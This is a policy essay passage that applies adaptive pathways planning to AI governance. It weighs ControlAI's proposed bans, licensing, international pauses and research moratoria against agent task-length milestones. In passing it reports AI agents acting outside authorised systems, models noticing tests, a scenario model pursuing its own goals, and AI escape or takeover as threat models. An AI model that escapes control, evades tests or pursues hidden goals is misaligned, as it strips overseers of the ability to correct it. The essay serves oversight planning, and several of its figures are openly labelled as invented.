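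By the end of 2026, the Hugging Face break-in and METR's report on Anthropic had shown AI systems doing at least some of what the two bans would forbid. In 2024 the bans would mainly have stopped companies from building something new, but in 2027 they would require companies to restrict or withdraw systems they already use. The law would therefore be different and would face different opponents.

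### The objective and four measures

The map that follows is an illustration. ControlAI did not draw it, and its numbers are invented unless a source appears beside them. It keeps ControlAI's objective, that for 20 years nobody develops an AI that people cannot control, and turns it into two minimum standards:

- When a frontier model acts outside the systems its developer has authorised, staff stop it within one hour.
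- Nobody trains a model that can do 128 hours of research work unaided, about three weeks' work, until independent reviewers accept the evidence that people can control it.

In July, OpenAI's agents missed the first standard by more than a day. In September, a person was reviewing the breach after 18 minutes, so that case met the standard's one-hour limit if staff stopped the model within the next 42 minutes. Under a standard of no breaches, both cases fail and the present measures have already reached their tipping point. Planners would have to choose a standard before drawing the map.

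The map's horizontal axis is the length of real research tasks that AI agents complete without help half the time. OpenAI's records suggest this length was a little over two hours in October 2026 and was doubling about every five months, so the map starts at roughly four hours in January 2027. The four measures are in order of severity.

| Measure | Stops meeting the objective when | Signposts | Lead time | What it closes off | Enabling actions |
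|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | Agents complete 16-hour tasks | Task length; time taken to stop a breach | none | A later pause on any model whose weights a company has published | Keep records of training runs and breaches |
| Licensing with audits | Agents complete 128-hour tasks | The same, as read by auditors; how often models recognise a test | 18 months | Quick releases; entry by small developers | Write tests, train auditors, pass standing powers |
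| Conditional pause between leading states | Developers can train a 128-hour model on 1,000 chips | Chips needed to match a known model | 3 years | One state's chance to use its lead | Register chips, rehearse inspections, draft the text |
| Long moratorium, with limits on research | The same point, which arrives later | The same; dangerous research that appears in print | 4 years | Medical and other uses of stronger AI; experienced teams | Agree which research is dangerous; learn to measure ability |

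The first tipping point rests on a guess that staff can check what an agent has done while its tasks last less than a day or two. Beyond that, safeguards become harder to build, and a company is less likely to wait for them while rivals go ahead. Auditors can provide adequate oversight for longer, but they can't inspect developers abroad, and a better model is more likely to notice that it is being tested. Experts would put both tipping points elsewhere, and an error of one doubling in task length moves each by four months or a year, depending on the rate of progress.

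The 18 months for licensing allow a year to pass a law quickly and six months to hire auditors. Three years to put a pause in place is optimistic. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which sets out model text for a ban on superintelligence, notes that the 1991 START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons followed nine years of intermittent negotiation.

### How long a pause can last

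A pause works only while inspectors can find whoever breaks it. Suppose the first 128-hour model takes 64,000 chips to train, and inspectors can reliably find any site with more than 1,000. Research makes training cheaper, even during a pause. If the number of chips needed halves every year, then after $n$ years it is

$$\frac{64{,}000}{2^n},$$

which reaches 1,000 after six years. Twenty years of halving would cut the number a millionfold, so a pause that limits only chips cannot last as long as ControlAI wants. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence could cause human extinction, has proposed limits on both. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training and also dangerous research.

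Suppose limits on research slow the halving to once in four years. The six halvings then take 24 years, which is enough. But if states start with a pause on chips alone and add the research limits $t$ years later, they have already used up $t$ halvings, and the whole arrangement lasts

$$t + 4(6 - t) = 24 - 3t \text{ years}.$$

Each year of delay shortens it by three years. To reach 20 years, states have to add the research limits within 16 months of the first 128-hour model. Nobody can make a published result unknown again, so this lock-in is stricter than any lock-in on the Waas.

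This part of the calculation supports ControlAI's position. A planner who starts with the mildest measure and tightens later may find that the strictest measure no longer works by the time they reach it.

### A slow future and a fast one

The table shows the dates if task length doubles every twelve months and if it doubles every four months. METR's separate benchmark series was doubling every four months in November.

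| | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks reach their tipping point (16 hours) | January 2029 | September 2027 |
| Decision point for licensing | July 2027 | March 2026 |
| Licensing reaches its tipping point (128 hours) | January 2032 | September 2028 |
| Decision point for the pause | January 2029 | September 2025 |
| Decision point for a moratorium that holds for 20 years | May 2029 | January 2026 |
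| Inspectors can no longer verify a pause on chips alone | January 2038 | September 2034 |

In the slow future, every route is open when the map begins. Parliament has until July 2027 to start on licensing, which replaces company frameworks in January 2029. Agents can complete 16-hour tasks by that January, and the leading states have to begin serious talks about a pause that month. They have until May to decide whether they also want limits on research. If reviewers accept by 2031 that people can control a model that completes 128-hour tasks, the pause never starts, and the states have lost only the time and effort they spent negotiating it.

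In the fast future, all three decision points have already passed at the start. If governments nevertheless start on every measure in January 2027, licensing is ready in July 2028, when agents complete tasks of about 90 hours, but two months later it is no longer enough. The pause arrives in January 2030. By then the best models could do about a year's work unaided, so states would have to lock away existing models as well as stop new ones. The moratorium follows in January 2031 and lasts until 2045, 17 years after the first 128-hour model and only three years short of ControlAI's goal. The larger failure is that no measure on the map meets the objective for 26 of the 36 months before the pause.

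A planner who sees this gap would look for a quicker measure, such as a law that lets the government order a developer to stop a training run. If the law took eight months to enact, as long as the EU took to postpone its high-risk rules, it would be in force in September 2027, just in time. Unlike a dike, such an order stops the hazard itself from growing, but only in the country that issues it. That country's developers might then have to pause for 28 months while foreign rivals continue, and few governments would accept that.

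Another option is a narrower first agreement. In 1963, after years of failed talks, American, British and Soviet negotiators finished a nuclear test ban in under two weeks by leaving out underground tests, the part that would have required inspections on each other's territory. The leading states could likewise begin with a freeze on the largest training runs, which are the easiest to detect from outside. If that took a year, the freeze would start in January 2028, four months after the company frameworks stopped being enough.

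Both futures therefore call for the same work in 2027: standing powers, tests for auditors, a register of chips and a draft agreement. None of it commits a government to a pause, and if progress turns out to be slow, the powers can go unused. After that, a government on the slow dates can wait two years before it starts to negotiate, whereas on the fast dates the map's recommendation is close to ControlAI's demand that countries act immediately. ControlAI and people who find its plan too drastic probably disagree partly about the doubling time. An official who can't settle that question should use the fast dates, as the invented town did with its sea.

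### AI plans that already branch

*AI 2027*, the best-known AI scenario, has two endings. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others published it in 2025, and it was influential enough that Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the story, researchers find signs that their company's newest model is working towards goals of its own, and a committee has to decide whether to keep using it. One choice leads to human extinction and the other to a permanent concentration of power.

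Kokotajlo's team has since described the future it would prefer in *AI 2040: Plan A*. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway AI self-improvement, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade of research into controlling it. Like *A Narrow Path*, the plan is a single route to a desired end, although the team wants the slowdown to remain reversible.

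Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, offers four plans in a 2025 post. Plan A assumes enough political will for an international agreement and a slowdown of roughly ten years. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years and uses it to work on safety. In Plan C, only the leading company is willing to use its lead this way, and in Plan D, a small group of its employees does what it can. Researchers at MIRI instead sort possible futures by government strategy: a worldwide halt, an American national project, light regulation of private companies, or states that hold each other back by threatening sabotage.

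| Plan | Branches | What decides between them | Has a trigger value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Two endings | A committee's vote on a suspect model | No |
| Greenblatt's Plans A to D | Four plans | How much governments and companies will do | No |
| MIRI's scenarios | Four strategies | What the leading governments choose | No |
| Wood's proposal | One start, two later switches | Progress in the science of intelligence | No |

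None of the four specifies a quantity and a value at which to switch. Greenblatt's and MIRI's branches also differ in kind from those on a pathways map. A water manager can choose between dredging and smaller ships, but nobody working on Plan D can choose Plan A, because political will decides which plan is possible. Growth in political will is hard to measure, although votes in parliament give some indication. MIRI wants governments to build the legal and technical means for a halt now and use them if the will appears, which is close to an enabling action.

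Wood comes nearest to a pathways plan. He would begin with a global agreement against specific steps towards superintelligence, starting from ControlAI's list. If the science of predicting an AI's abilities goes badly, the parties would switch to a ban on all significant improvements to AI. If it goes well, they would let a single international body build superintelligence. The plan has an objective, a first step, two transfer stations and something to monitor, which is progress in that science. To turn that progress into a trigger, the parties could have scientists predict each new model's task length before anyone runs it, and count the science as going well if nine out of ten predictions fall within a factor of two of the measured length. Those figures are invented, but scientists could start collecting such predictions now.

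*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes a different kind of fallback, a four-phase plan for a developer with limited resources for safety. It warns that the most likely result is arguably an AI takeover against human wishes. Step 3 of DAPP would remove this plan from the map because it misses the objective from the start. But someone with no better plan still needs it, so planners should record such fallbacks and keep them clearly separate from the routes that meet the objective.

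### The case for one fixed chain

Supporters of a plan like ControlAI's can argue against adding branches. People who need to coordinate without trusting each other look for an option that stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. "No AI that improves other AIs" stands out, whereas people could haggle over whether a 128-hour limit should be 100 or 150. The threshold experiments that Mengesha cites also support this argument, since cooperation collapsed when players did not know exactly where the danger began.

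A single demand is also easier to campaign for. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* has two steps, designing policies against superintelligence and then informing every relevant person in the democratic process. A member of parliament can promise a constituent to vote for a ban, but it is hard to imagine one making a similar promise about a pathways map.

A chain of dated steps also makes failure easier to see. If a law says that licensing begins in January 2029, voters can check in February whether it has. An adaptive plan gives officials more room to explain why it is not yet time to act, as happened in Hawke's Bay.

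Adaptive plans also make backsliding easier to miss. People expect these plans to change, so they can mistake a weaker rule for a sign that the plan is working. Anthropic dropped a threshold and the US government raised its chip limits through ordinary revisions. If either rule had been a fixed 20-year prohibition, anyone who wanted an exception would have had to argue openly for breaking it.

The most important argument is about harms that nobody can correct afterwards. Founding Fuel's *Why AI needs a new safety architecture* reports on a study by the Strategic Foresight Group, released in Geneva in July 2026. The article notes that regulators usually learn from failure, as when financial crises and aircraft accidents led to better rules, but that some AI failures may leave no second chance. Pathways planners also learn as they go, and they expect a measure that falls slightly short to do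 limited damage before the next one replaces it. An AI that permanently escaped human control would leave them no chance to switch measures, and their signpost might not give a clear warning until it was too late.

### Replies from the pathways side

The argument about accountability is the easiest to answer, because a proper pathways map contains more deadlines than a chain does. It shows when parliament must decide on licensing as well as when licensing must start, so voters can complain 18 months earlier. The Hawke's Bay plan lacked those dates. But the map also lets a minister point to the later of two dates, so the government should publish one date for each decision, taken from the fast future, and name the person who may move it.

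Fixed dates also have a poor record on backsliding, as the EU's high-risk rules showed. A rule is protected mainly by how hard it is to amend, and planners can design that. A regulator could have the power to bring a trigger forward on its own, while delaying one would need a vote in parliament after a year's notice. This would slow a company or agency that wanted a weaker rule, but it would do little against a parliament that wanted one. Parliaments would have to keep ControlAI's promise for 20 years.

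ControlAI's focal point is less clear than it looks. Engineers already use AI to write and test new AI, so a ban on AIs that improve other AIs needs a line between a tool and an independent researcher. ControlAI draws that line with the phrase "at machine speed", which a court would have to interpret. Its ban on AIs that can break out of their environment needs a test of that ability, with a pass mark. So a fixed plan also contains thresholds, and it is safer to set and test them in advance. The simple slogan is still useful for winning support, and campaigners could use it for the first step of a branching plan.

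The map has to change to account for irreversible harm. The usual advice to start small comes from cases where the big step can't be undone, such as replacing the fleet on the Waas or choosing a site for a barrier in London. With AI, the irreversible step may be training a model or publishing its weights. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when one option can be undone and the other can't, the prospect of learning more is in itself a reason to avoid the irreversible one for now. The reasoning that led the Waas planners to dredge a little can therefore lead an AI planner to begin with strict limits.

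A moratorium also does irreversible harm. Wood reports the objection that restrictions would hold back tools that could help with cancer, ageing and climate change, and people who die waiting for a treatment gain nothing when the restrictions end. This harm grows every year, but a government can stop adding to it by lifting a mistaken moratorium, whereas nobody can recover a model that has escaped.

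### A map that starts with limits

The first stretch of such a map has no branches. Two of ControlAI's rules belong there, the ban on AIs that can break out and the ban on improvement at machine speed, because breaking either could do damage that no later measure can repair. A ban on publishing the weights of models above the 16-hour mark would also belong there. The rules on licences and safety justifications can follow the signposts because they are adjustable. An auditor who has been too strict can approve next month what she refused this month.

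The plan would differ from ControlAI's mainly in how it ends. ControlAI wants its limits to last at least 20 years. The map's limits could last at least, say, five years and then continue by default. Reviewers could lift a limit only after accepting evidence that people can control the systems it covers. If the science never succeeds, the limits would last as long as ControlAI's, or until inspectors can no longer enforce them. If it succeeds in the tenth year, people would get the benefits ten years sooner.

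Every review is also a chance to lift a limit by mistake. Suppose reviewers wrongly accept the evidence 2% of the time, and their errors are independent. With a review every year from the fifth to the nineteenth, the chance of at least one wrong approval is

$$1 - 0.98^{15} \approx 26\%.$$

With reviews only in the fifth, tenth and fifteenth years, it falls to about 6%. ControlAI's fixed term avoids this risk until the term runs out. The Dutch delta's six-year cycle would suit the decision to relax a limit, but a trigger for tightening should be able to take effect at any time. A panel's errors may not be independent, because developers would have years to learn what persuades its members, so the members should change between reviews.

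Under either plan, the limits cannot protect anyone until they are adopted, and adopting them is equally hard. Phase 0 consists of national laws, and an American law does not bind Chinese developers. In the fast future, the leading states reach a full agreement in January 2030 whether planners call it Phase 1 or a transfer station. ControlAI's summary calls on countries to start immediately but omits lead times, so readers cannot see that the decision point for some measures may have passed in 2025. Adding lead times would be worthwhile even for someone who rejects every branch on the map.
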